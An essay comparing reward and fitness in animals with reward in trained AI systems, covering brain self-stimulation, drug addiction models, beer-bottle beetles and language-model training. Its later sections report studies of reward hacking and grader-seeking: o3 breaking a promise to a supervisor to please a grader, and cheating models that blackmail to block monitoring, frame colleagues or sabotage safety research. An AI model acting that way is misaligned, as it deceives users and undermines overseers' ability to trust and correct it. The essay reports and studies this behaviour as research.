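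### Rats that stimulate their own brains

James Olds discovered rewarding brain stimulation by accident. He had put a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open enclosure, where he could press a button to give it a quarter-second of current. The rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last shock, according to a memoir of Olds from the National Academy of Sciences (2024). An article Olds wrote in 1956, reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, adds that an animal stimulated on its way to food stopped there and never went on to the food.

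In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats send electric current into their own brains by pressing a lever. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region of the forebrain, spent 75% to 92% of their time responding when the lever delivered current and 6% to 21% when it did not.

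In later experiments with a pedal, which Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes, the rate depended on where the electrode was:

| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Any position, with no current (after the first hour) | about 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just ahead of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
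| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Part of the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

These rates alone do not show that the rats wanted the current, because it might have made them repeat their last movement. Olds therefore put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats' first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, took over 100 seconds on the first day and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. In a straight runway, rats ran much faster for current than for food. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the current, and put up with shocks far more painful than those that rats unfed for 24 hours put up with to reach food.

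Some rats never seemed to get enough stimulation. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times in total whether it had one hour or 24. Olds also found that the body's basic drives often changed how much rats wanted the current. Some electrodes may therefore act on circuits that still respond to the body's needs, in which case the current bypasses only part of the critic.

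The results were hard to reconcile with Hull's theory, because the current added excitation to the brain instead of relieving a need. They also show that machine and animal reward do not match exactly. Rats with well-placed electrodes began searching for more stimulation after their first shock, so the current rewards them without earlier pairing and counts as a primary reward. Evolution cannot have selected rats for liking electrodes, so it must have hard-wired the circuits that the current acts on. A primary reward is then anything that activates those circuits without training, even if the animal's ancestors never encountered it.

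### Cocaine and an error that never reaches zero

With an ordinary reward, learning stops once the animal predicts the reward correctly, because δ is then zero. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, a paper from 2004, proposes that cocaine prevents this. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whatever the animal expects. If dopamine carries δ, the drug adds to the error itself. Slightly simplified, the error becomes

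δ = max[r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D]

D is the dopamine surge from the drug, and "max" selects the larger of the two quantities in the brackets.

Adding D to the usual error would not be enough. It would act like an extra reward of that size, and learning would eventually cancel it. Redish's formula also makes D the smallest error possible, so every dose raises the value of whatever led to it. His simulations use an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of 0.025. If V moves by half of each error, γ is 1 and nothing of value follows the reward, the state before the reward has these values:

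| Rewards or doses received | Food | Drug, if D were only an extra reward | Drug, in Redish's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 13.43 |

At first the drug is worth about as much as the food. After the sixth dose, each dose adds 0.0125 to its value, and by the thousandth the drug is worth more than a food reward ten times as large. In the model, the same mechanism therefore produces both casual use and the compulsive use that follows.

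Redish also predicts that a higher price should reduce drug use, but by less than it reduces the use of natural rewards, and by less and less as use continues. Rewarding people for not taking the drug should work best early on. Dopamine should rise in response to both a cue for cocaine and the cocaine itself, even in experienced animals. Other researchers had already measured both rises in rats, but their measurements support his account less than they seem to, because cocaine raises dopamine whether or not the brain treats the rise as an error.

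Redish thinks it "highly unlikely" that the value really grows without limit. When he let each dose reduce the effectiveness of dopamine by 1%, the simulated animals behaved much as before, but every value stayed finite. Lucas, Mokri and colleagues (2009) revised the model so that long exposure to the drug raises the threshold for reward. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) take a broader view, treating addiction as a malfunction of the decision-making system.

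### Testing the drug model

Redish's sharpest prediction is that blocking should not occur when the reward is cocaine. Blocking kept rats from learning about a sound when the light presented with it already predicted banana pellets. With cocaine, the prediction error is always at least D, so an animal should learn about a new cue even if another cue already predicts the drug.

Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) report in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* that the first cue did block learning about the second in that experiment, which contradicts the prediction.

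The contradiction is less damaging if D is small. With D at 0.025 and a learning rate of 0.1, each pairing adds only 0.0025 to the value of the new cue, or 0.15 after 60 pairings, which an experiment could easily fail to distinguish from zero. But if D is that small, the value of the drug also grows slowly, and the model is less useful for explaining addiction.

Jaffe and colleagues defend the idea differently, arguing that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. The error signal is a brief burst of firing in dopamine neurons. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine but inhibits the neurons' firing, whereas nicotine strengthens the bursts. This defence keeps Redish's mechanism but no longer applies it to cocaine, the drug he designed it for.

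In the experiment, 134 rats received either nicotine or food as a reward. For ten days, a light or a tone came with the reward 15 times a day. For four more days, a second cue accompanied the first. In control rats, the first cue never came with the reward, so it could not block learning about the second. All the rats could then press two levers, one of which produced the second cue. The table shows the share of presses on that lever, where 0.5 means no preference.

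| Reward | First cue had predicted the reward | First cue had not predicted the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The food rats showed blocking, but the nicotine rats did not. However, neither nicotine score was reliably above 0.5, so those rats may have learned nothing about the second cue, leaving nothing to block. Jaffe and colleagues therefore looked at the seven rats that had worked hardest for the first nicotine cue. These rats scored 0.74 for the second cue, but the same lever produced the cue in both tests, so some of them may have favoured the lever rather than the cue.

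Rats' choices also cast doubt on the idea that cocaine becomes more valuable than everything else. According to *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, most rats rank it below sweetened water. Rats may work hard for cocaine when each dose requires more lever presses than the last, but cocaine is a stimulant that increases their activity in general. When the researchers added a ten-minute break after each dose, the rats worked much less for cocaine, and about as hard as for sweetened water. Redish could reply that a drug overtakes other rewards only after enough doses, and that a large enough alternative reward can always compete with it.

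Even if Redish's formula is wrong, drugs remain an example of reward without reproductive benefit, since rats work for cocaine even though it brings them neither food nor a mate. If the formula is right, cocaine corrupts the error that the learner computes from the reward signal r, rather than imitating r itself. The failure then occurs inside the agent, and even a perfect critic could not prevent it.

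### Beetles on beer bottles

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, describe male jewel beetles that tried to mate with beer bottles in Western Australia. They found a male clinging to a bottle by the roadside and trying to insert its genitals into the glass. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), the biologists then laid four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the biologists removed it. Another male stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

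Female jewel beetles are large and golden brown, with small bumps all over. The bottles were also golden brown, with bumps near the base, and Gwynne and Rentz suggest that the colour and the light reflected from the bumps attracted the males. Beer was not the attraction, because the bottles had long been dry. Van Den Berg (2021), in *This beetle’s misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, calls the bottle a supernormal stimulus, one that produces an exaggerated response. According to KUNC, the males lost interest once the brewers switched to smooth glass.

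These beetles had normal brains, which evaluated possible mates as their ancestors' brains had, by responding to colour and texture rather than fertility. Crew explains in *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* that the males look for the flightless females while flying a metre or two above the ground. From that height, a rough visual test was probably good enough until people left bottles by the road and the males mistook them for females.

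Sucralose is a substitute for sugar, but the gut of a mouse that drinks it detects no sugar, and the mouse can learn to prefer another drink. A male beetle that tries to mate with a bottle gets no later signal about whether it has fertilised any eggs, so it cannot learn that the bottle was a mistake. Substitutes should therefore be most harmful when the animal cannot detect the real benefit.

It is less certain that the beetles experienced reward at all. Gwynne and Rentz observed what attracts males, but not whether males learn from it. A male might mount anything brown and bumpy as a fixed response, without any reward signal. An experimenter could test whether males return to places where they have found bottles.

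### Sex with contraception

When a couple use contraception, the partner is real and the critic responds as it did in their ancestors, but they do not conceive. No immediate reward signal depends on conception, so the prediction error during sex is the same either way, and experience does not make protected sex less rewarding. Unlike the beetles, the couple know they are preventing conception. They can foresee a birth and have reasons to avoid or postpone it.

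In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, Ainslie (2024) argues that the connection between reward and evolutionary success is "purely historic" and can even be adversarial. He gives the example of birth control, which he says makes people better off while reducing the number of their offspring.

Fewer births do not always mean lower fitness. Borgstede points out in *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value* that offspring born early in a parent's life often survive less well, so an animal that waits may end up with more grandchildren. A couple who use contraception to delay having children may therefore lose no fitness. The clear examples of reward without reproductive success are people who end up with fewer descendants than they otherwise would have.

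If reliable contraception lasts for many generations, selection should favour rewards tied more closely to children, such as a wish for a baby, because sexual desire alone will no longer be enough to produce children. Ainslie makes a similar point about drugs. He suggests that a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations may be a sign that selection is correcting the problem, but says that any such correction takes generations.

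### A link to past environments

The formula for the optimal reward function suggests that primary reward is linked to reproductive success only historically and statistically, so these cases do not show that the link is absent. For a living animal, the average fitness in the formula is an average over the environments of its ancestors. This does not guarantee that reward will lead to reproductive success in a single life or in a new environment.

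Suppose that a strong taste for sweet food adds 0.1 offspring in nine out of ten environments and subtracts 0.5 in the tenth. The average effect is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04, so selection favours the taste although it harms one animal in ten. If harmful environments later make up half of the total, the average effect drops to −0.2, but the animals still find sweet food as rewarding as before.

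This reading accounts for electrodes, beer bottles and contraceptives, perhaps too easily, because researchers might attribute any harmful reward to a changed environment. Observations of living animals could still count against it if the animals found something rewarding without training that their ancestors had often encountered and that had usually lowered their fitness. Electrodes and beer bottles do not meet this description. Drugs that occur naturally in plants come closer, although the animals' ancestors never injected them in purified form.

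Singh and colleagues' claim is also about the past, but it needs correcting because selection acted on the reward function as a whole. Some of what the function now rewards may never have been useful.

### Reward and fitness when nothing has changed

All of these examples involve something new to the animal's environment. Several researchers have used mathematical models to work out how closely reward should follow fitness when the environment stays the same.

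In Borgstede's derivation, the reinforcer value of spending a little more time on an activity equals the expected effect of that extra time on fitness. For example, if another hour of foraging adds 0.03 to an animal's expected number of offspring and another hour of courtship adds 0.01, the hour of foraging has three times the reinforcer value. The result assumes that animals behave as if they were maximising reinforcer value, an assumption Borgstede makes only for environments to which they have adapted. He also criticises Singh and colleagues for using food intake to represent fitness, because the effect of a meal on reproduction varies with the animal and its circumstances.

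Borgstede uses "reinforcer value" to mean whatever an animal's behaviour appears to maximise, which need not correspond to anything in the brain. His result is therefore compatible with the foraging simulation, where the best agents' behaviour served fitness well even though nearly all their reward came from variety.

Teichmann, Alonso and Broom (2015), in *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness*, try to reconcile reward and fitness in a model of a predator that eats both toxic prey and harmless prey that look the same. They assume that the predator population is stable, so that what a predator gains from its prey exactly covers its living costs. They then calculate how nutritious each prey animal must be. In a much simplified version, with the cost of the poison equal to the square of the toxicity,

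nutritional value = living costs ÷ number of prey + toxicity²

A predator with living costs of 20 that catches 10 harmless prey needs a value of 2 from each. If the prey have a toxicity of 2, it needs 6 from each. If the prey are harmless but the predator catches only 5, it needs 4 from each.

Teichmann and colleagues conclude that reward maximisation and fitness maximisation can be compatible. Their conclusion depends largely on the assumption that gains and costs balance. They calculate the value that would make gains equal costs, but do not show that a real predator's reward signal has that value. They also measure fitness as energy instead of offspring, which leaves out most of the ways reward and fitness could differ.

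### When cooperation itself is rewarding

Reward and fitness can diverge in an unchanging environment if animals learn from each other's behaviour. *Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2018) simulates pairs of animals that repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, an animal can cooperate, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises its partner's by a larger amount b, or defect, which changes neither payoff. An animal's average payoff determines how many offspring it has. But the rewards it learns from are four inherited numbers, one for each outcome of a round, and these can evolve freely.

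The table gives the payoffs for a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. It also ranks the outcomes by payoff and by the average reward that evolved in the simulations.

| Outcome for the animal | Payoff | Rank by payoff | Rank by evolved reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects while its partner cooperates | 3 | 1st | 2nd |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Both defect | 0 | 3rd | 1st |
| Cooperates while its partner defects | −1 | 4th | 4th |

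On average, the animals found mutual defection the most rewarding outcome, although it adds nothing to their fitness. The way pairs learn explains why. A pair settles permanently on one outcome only if both animals find it rewarding. Two animals that find mutual cooperation rewarding can settle on it and earn 2 each per round. If they also find mutual defection rewarding and being exploited unpleasant, they learn to defect against a selfish partner, so selfish animals cannot spread at their expense.

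Dridi and Akçay find that rewards of this general kind, which make mutual cooperation pleasant and exploitation unpleasant, tend to be stable. Cooperation can then be a primary reward, like play. Animals that found cooperating rewarding whatever their partner did lost to every other type in two-way contests, and survived only in mixed populations under special conditions. Selfish animals, which found only defection rewarding, did better, dominating the simulations about 15% to 20% of the time, whatever the ratio of benefit to cost. The model therefore does not predict a single best reward function, even for one species playing one game.

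The researchers attribute the gap between reward and payoff to a limitation of the animals, which respond to one round at a time although they play many. The result resembles the earlier simulations in this respect, but here the best reward for one animal also depends on what its partner finds rewarding.

Dridi and Akçay cite brain studies in which people found cooperation rewarding, but there is little direct evidence from other species. The result also depends on how long partners stay together. Most simulated pairs played 150 rounds, and 50 rounds gave a similar outcome. With only 10 rounds, animals that could learn either to cooperate or to defect did not have time to settle on one, and selfish rewards became most common at every ratio of benefit to cost.

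## Trained AI systems: what plays the part of primary reward

Natural selection shaped the primary rewards of animals, but developers choose the rewards of an AI system, and their methods differ from one kind of system to another. The match with animals looks closest for game-playing programs. It is looser for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they learn most of what they know by predicting text, before they receive any reward.

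### Code, human judgments and software tests

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small neural networks to find a coloured object in a maze. A few lines of code give the network a reward of 1 when it reaches the object and −0.1 for every other step. A network that reaches the object in five steps gets a total of 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6, and one that fails to reach it in the full 200 steps gets −20. This code is the critic. The programmers wrote it, and the network cannot change it.

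After training, the critic normally has no effect, because the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) stay fixed. Programs that search ahead are a partial exception. AlphaZero learned chess from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it still applies these values whenever its search reaches the end of an imagined game.

Nobody can write a few lines of code that recognise a helpful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people therefore compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

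1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance, and a lead of two points to 88%. The language model then trains with the score as its reward.

This critic is learned, whereas evolution hard-wired the critic in the original match. It is still outside the agent, since it learned from people's judgments and usually stays fixed while the language model trains. But a learned critic can pick up accidental patterns. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept apologising, which raised its score, until training collapsed. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats this as a general risk, because too much optimisation against a reward model eventually harms performance on the true objective.

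A computer can often check the answer to a mathematics or programming problem. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) uses puzzles in which the reward function extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the correct path through a graph. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom gave a weight of 4 to passing software tests and 1 to setting out the reasoning in the right format. If both checks are all-or-nothing, a program that cheats its way past the tests can earn a reward of 5, while an honest attempt that fails them earns at most 1.

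| Learner | Critic | Who fixed the critic | Is the critic learned? | Does it still work after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Evaluating circuits in the body and brain | Evolution | Mostly not | Yes, since learning continues for life |
| Maze network | A few lines of code | Programmers | No | No |
| Language model trained on human feedback | Reward model | Developers, using people's judgments | Yes | Usually not |
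| Language model trained with automatic checks | Tests or an answer key | Engineers | No | Usually not |

Users may run their own tests on code that a trained model writes, and the model may read the results. These results give the model information, but they no longer change its weights, so they are not reward in the sense used in this comparison.

Whether a trained AI system has a counterpart to learned value depends partly on the training method. Brown and Young trained their networks with PPO, which normally includes an adaptive critic that learns to estimate value. Many language models now train with GRPO, which has no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If four programs score 5, 1, 1 and 1, the average is 2, so the first program is 3 above it and every word in that program gets the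 same credit. GRPO doesn't estimate how promising a half-written program is, so nothing in the algorithm corresponds to secondary reward, although the model may form such estimates internally.

### Does training resemble evolution or a lifetime?

People often predict a trained system's goals using one of two analogies. One compares training to evolution, with reward as fitness and the trained model as an animal. If this analogy holds, the model should pursue things that accompanied reward during training without caring about reward itself, much as people who use contraception want sex without wanting more descendants.

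If training resembles learning within a lifetime, the reward function corresponds to innate drives, as Singh and colleagues proposed. The model's goals should then come to include the things its critic rewards and the things that predict them. The reward signal itself might also become a goal, as it seems to for rats with electrodes in their brains. As long as the critic keeps working, further experience should be able to correct these goals.

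The evolutionary analogy is limited because training and evolution make changes differently. Evolution selects genes, which build a brain with its own reward function, and that brain then learns over a lifetime. Training directly adjusts the network that acts and need not put a reward function inside it. Training therefore resembles only the inner of the two searches in the simulations of Singh and colleagues. Engineers can also look at the result and rewrite the reward, whereas evolution has no foresight.

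The lifetime analogy no longer holds once training ends. A rat eventually stops pressing a lever for a light that no longer leads to food, but a finished language model keeps its goals because no more reward arrives to correct them. Unlike a rat, a language model also begins reinforcement learning with a vast amount of human writing in its memory, including descriptions of rewards, graders and cheating.

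The maze experiments support the lifetime analogy for small networks that learn from scratch. Brown and Young trained 12 networks to find one object each, such as a red cross, and trained 96 more to find a first object and then a second. They then put each network in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. The networks' preferences were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects a network would reach more often, with about 90% accuracy on pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour.

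Networks also kept valuing features of their first object after training on the second. In these runs, the second set of mazes contained only the new object, so the old values had little chance to extinguish. When the two objects shared a feature, the networks valued the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have, which resembles blocking in rats. Brown and Young predicted many of these preferences with a model partly inspired by the Rescorla–Wagner rule for animal learning. But reversing the order of the two objects could change a network's final preferences considerably, so the reward function alone does not determine what a system ends up pursuing.

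### Turner's argument that reward need not become a goal

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents will not generally seek reward. The argument starts from what reward does to a network. In the simplest method of the kind Turner discusses, the update after an action is

change in weights = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in state s, ∇ gives the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely, R is the reward that followed, and α is the learning rate. R only scales the change, so doubling R doubles its size, and the network need never receive R as input. Brown and Young's networks, for instance, received a picture of the maze but not the reward.

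Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens that processing. The robot may later learn what the button does, but its training has given it no desire to press it. It now pursues clearing rubbish, and even has a reason not to press the button, because rewarding itself for pressing buttons would make it worse at clearing rubbish.

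One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If reward comes only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproduction but produced animals that want other things. Turner concludes that designers should treat reward as a tool for building habits of thought, not as a statement of how good each outcome is.

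The formula shows that an agent can learn from reward without wanting it, but not that agents won't want it. Turner originally saw no reason why early training would particularly strengthen thoughts about reward. In 2025 Turner acknowledged that this view had overlooked language models, which can already think about reward when training with reward begins. Whether training strengthens those thoughts is then an empirical question.

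### Agents that plan

Turner's argument mainly concerns methods that learn without planning. An agent that plans with a model of the world can predict where each action leads, estimate the reward there and choose the action with the highest total. If someone tells it that the food has moved, it can change its route without first making a wasted trip. Such an agent does seek reward, or at least its own estimate of reward.

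Training without planning can also produce an agent that tracks reward. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the rewards swap from time to time. A network without memory keeps choosing the old lever after a swap, until training slowly changes its weights. A network that receives its recent rewards as an input, and trains through many swaps, can learn to change levers after a few zeros in a row, and can keep doing so with its weights frozen. The update formula above could have trained both networks. The maze networks could not have learned this behavior, since they had no reward input.

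People plan, so their behaviour might show whether planners seek reward. Many people say they would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that simulated perfect experiences, and some die to protect others. Most people avoid heroin even though they expect it to feel very good. But Turner concedes that most people would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself if they could have only one, and some devote their lives to new and enjoyable experiences.

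Avoiding heroin is weak evidence for Turner's view, because a person who foresees withdrawal and poverty may be seeking the most reward in the long run. Refusing the machine is better evidence, but the thought of abandoning one's family may feel bad enough to outweigh all the pleasures the machine would bring. Human behaviour seems to rule out the view that intelligent planners always pursue reward above everything else, but it gives little reason to think they never pursue it.

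Performance in training cannot establish what motivates an AI system. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a desire for reward, a set of habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all produce behaviour that earns high reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking a natural possibility because it is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning about how reward serves another end. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that such comparisons leave out how a model's motives might change when it reflects on them. Researchers need situations in which these motives lead to different actions to tell them apart.

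### Testing whether models follow the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such situations by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, so that the model could not simply imitate an AI system in the text.

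Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a coding task. It could complete the task by breaking the promise, and the table shows how often each copy did so.

| Version of o3 | Believed that the grader rewards finishing | Believed that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or leadership, but its behaviour in conflicts between users and leadership changed much less, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to any preference they read about. The increase was clear on some coding tests and uncertain on others.

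To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party. But a model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four tests, which they attribute mostly to weak training. They also examined a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. The grader's supposed preference shifted that version's coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the original model. In Kimi K2.5, training to cheat raised the shift only from 2 points to 15.

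These results contradict the view that reward never becomes something a trained model pursues, at least if following the grader's preferences counts as pursuing reward. They fit much better with Turner's account of the mechanism, in which training strengthens the reasoning that comes before a high score. In a model that already knows about graders, some of that reasoning is about graders. Højmark and colleagues do not try to determine whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. In animal terms, approval could be a learned reward, or the grader could be a cue that triggers a habit.

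### What models learn from rewarded cheating

In 2025 Anthropic reported that language models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems and altered the tests to make them wrong. The model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by copying in the tests' expected answers.

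Models that learned to cheat scored higher on a general measure of misbehaviour, which included scenarios where a model could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. In other runs, the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models also learned to cheat, but they misbehaved about as little elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat.

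The critic rewarded the same cheating in both sets of runs, so the difference must come from the instructions. The update formula allows for this difference, because the instructions are part of the state s, but does not predict it. A likely explanation is that the model had already learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission makes cheating an ordinary part of the task, so rewarding it does not strengthen the other bad behaviour. A rat learning to press a lever has no comparable knowledge linking lever-pressing to good or bad character.

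Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this understanding in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after training that rewarded cheating, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, while cheating models that had not seen the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. So a model's stated opinion of an act can be a poor predictor of what it learns when that act is rewarded.

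Jose and Stastny found that invented documents could steer later learning predictably when they created a new association, but failed when they had to override an old one. Højmark and colleagues also used invented documents to change beliefs, but the invented preferences about quotation marks were new to the model, so those failures count less against their results.

Golechha and colleagues got less consistent results when they tried to reproduce Anthropic's finding. Most of their models learned to cheat when the instructions described how, but how much they misbehaved in other ways varied widely. In a version where the models had learned about the cheats from documents, two training runs of the same small model produced models that framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of tests. Two runs of a larger model gave rates of 25% and 15%. Rewarded cheating can evidently spread to other behaviour, but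 how far it spreads depends on details that nobody yet understands well.

Models may also exploit a reward they have never trained on. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models played simple grid games with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. They had not trained on the games, yet they collected high rewards and did poorly on the hidden objective. Some of this behavior may reflect misunderstanding, since even moves that looked safe were sometimes safe by accident.

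### Byrnes and the design of reward functions

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has built a research programme on the lifetime analogy. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that the brain's reward function consists of innate drives, computed mainly in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from these drives. Because the drives sometimes lead to compassion, Byrnes hopes that understanding them could help engineers design AI systems that care about people.

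Byrnes thinks that researchers neglect the question of what the reward function should be. A textbook on reinforcement learning may spend a few paragraphs on it and the rest on how to maximise reward, and neuroscience has a similar imbalance. Designing a reward function is hard partly because a critic can respond only to what it detects. A penalty for lying, for example, applies only to lies the critic catches, so it may teach an agent to lie more carefully.

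Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. It begins life with little useful content and learns from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and supplies the signals that train the learning part. In the original match, the steering part is roughly the internal environment and the learning part is roughly the agent. The boundaries differ slightly because dopamine neurons lie in the midbrain, within the steering part, but the error they appear to signal depends on learned values.

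People feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a respected colleague, even though a fixed steering part cannot contain the concept of a respected colleague. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains in the magazine Asterisk how Byrnes accounts for this. Circuits in the learning part, which Byrnes calls thought assessors, learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. One might predict laughter. Babies first laugh when someone tickles them, which involves slight signs of danger but no real threat. As the child grows, the same circuit learns to respond to jokes and awkward conversations. Each thought assessor resembles an adaptive critic for one innate signal, and Byrnes suspects that there are hundreds or thousands of them.

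Byrnes argues that kindness and justice must also start in the steering part, and uses MuZero, a planning program from DeepMind, as an example. If MuZero's reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never begin to fight for justice. This shows that such an agent needs some reward, but not that justice needs an innate reward of its own, since people could learn to value justice because it leads to approval or safety. Byrnes also cites more direct evidence from rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting and social behaviour, as others control aggression.

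### Cell types in the learning and steering parts

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, support the division with counts of cell types, and credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea. New atlases of the mouse brain sort neurons by the genes they use. One, by Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), lists 5,205 clusters of neurons. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* found the most types in the midbrain rather than the cortex, followed by the hypothalamus and two lower parts of the brainstem, the pons and medulla.

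Chen and Macosko attribute the difference to what each part has to do. A general learning system can grow by adding copies of the same circuit, as engineers enlarge a neural network without rewriting its code. The human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years, largely through such copying. Innate behaviour needs special circuits for each task. Swallowing, for instance, requires dozens of muscles to contract in order and in time with breathing. Because innate behaviour depends on many separately evolved circuits, one would expect it to involve many types of cell.

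The counts fit this explanation, but they also fit others. *Can We Explain Thousands of Molecularly Identified Mouse Neuronal Types?* raises the possibility that the positions in which neurons develop could account for their variety. Even if the varied cells do carry out innate rules, those rules need not concern reward. Swallowing and breathing, for example, are innate but do not require a signal that trains the cortex. Experiments that stimulate particular cells provide more direct evidence about reward. Chen and Macosko cite rodent studies in which activating specific groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea or something like loneliness.

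Some scientists reject the idea that the cortex starts with so little. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides hold that it contains specialised modules shaped by evolution. Others compare the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has already trained. If either group is right, the innate part of human motivation may extend well beyond the hypothalamus and brainstem, and copying only those regions' reward function into a machine would leave part of it out.

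The programme could also succeed as neuroscience but, as Marblestone notes, it may still tell us little about AI safety if language models turn out to be sufficient for general intelligence. Byrnes regards language models as a different kind of system, which gets its abilities overwhelmingly by imitating human text. That difference shrinks as companies train language models more heavily with reward, and the o3 results suggest that such training can change what a model pursues.

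Chen and Macosko suggest that language models are hard to align because they lack the many opposing drives that evolution gave animals. They also point out that people, who have these drives, still overeat sugar and become addicted to drugs. Adding drives may help keep each one in check, but every added drive also gives the learner another signal to exploit.

### Preferences as learned values

A related proposal is that human preferences are mostly the learned values of the brain's adaptive critic. On this view, a person who values freedom has learned to associate the idea with later reward, by the same process that makes a light valuable to a rat. Some evidence suggests that this process can also give value to things other than food. Dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to a cue that reveals how much water is coming, even when the cue does not change the amount.

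One objection to the proposal is that if an idea alone can be valuable, we might expect people to spend their lives daydreaming. Supporters answer that real rewards have a stronger influence than imagined ones. Someone who imagines a meal all afternoon is still hungry in the evening, and learns that imagining food does not lead to eating it. This seems plausible, but the brain would also need a way to distinguish a plan from a fantasy, which the proposal only sketches.

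The innate critic of a person who has never taken heroin would probably respond strongly to a first dose, yet the person does not want one. This may be because the adaptive critic has learned to give a low value to the life that heroin leads to. But part of the reluctance may come from habits that no longer depend on any estimate of value. If so, even a complete list of the adaptive critic's values would not describe all of the person's preferences.

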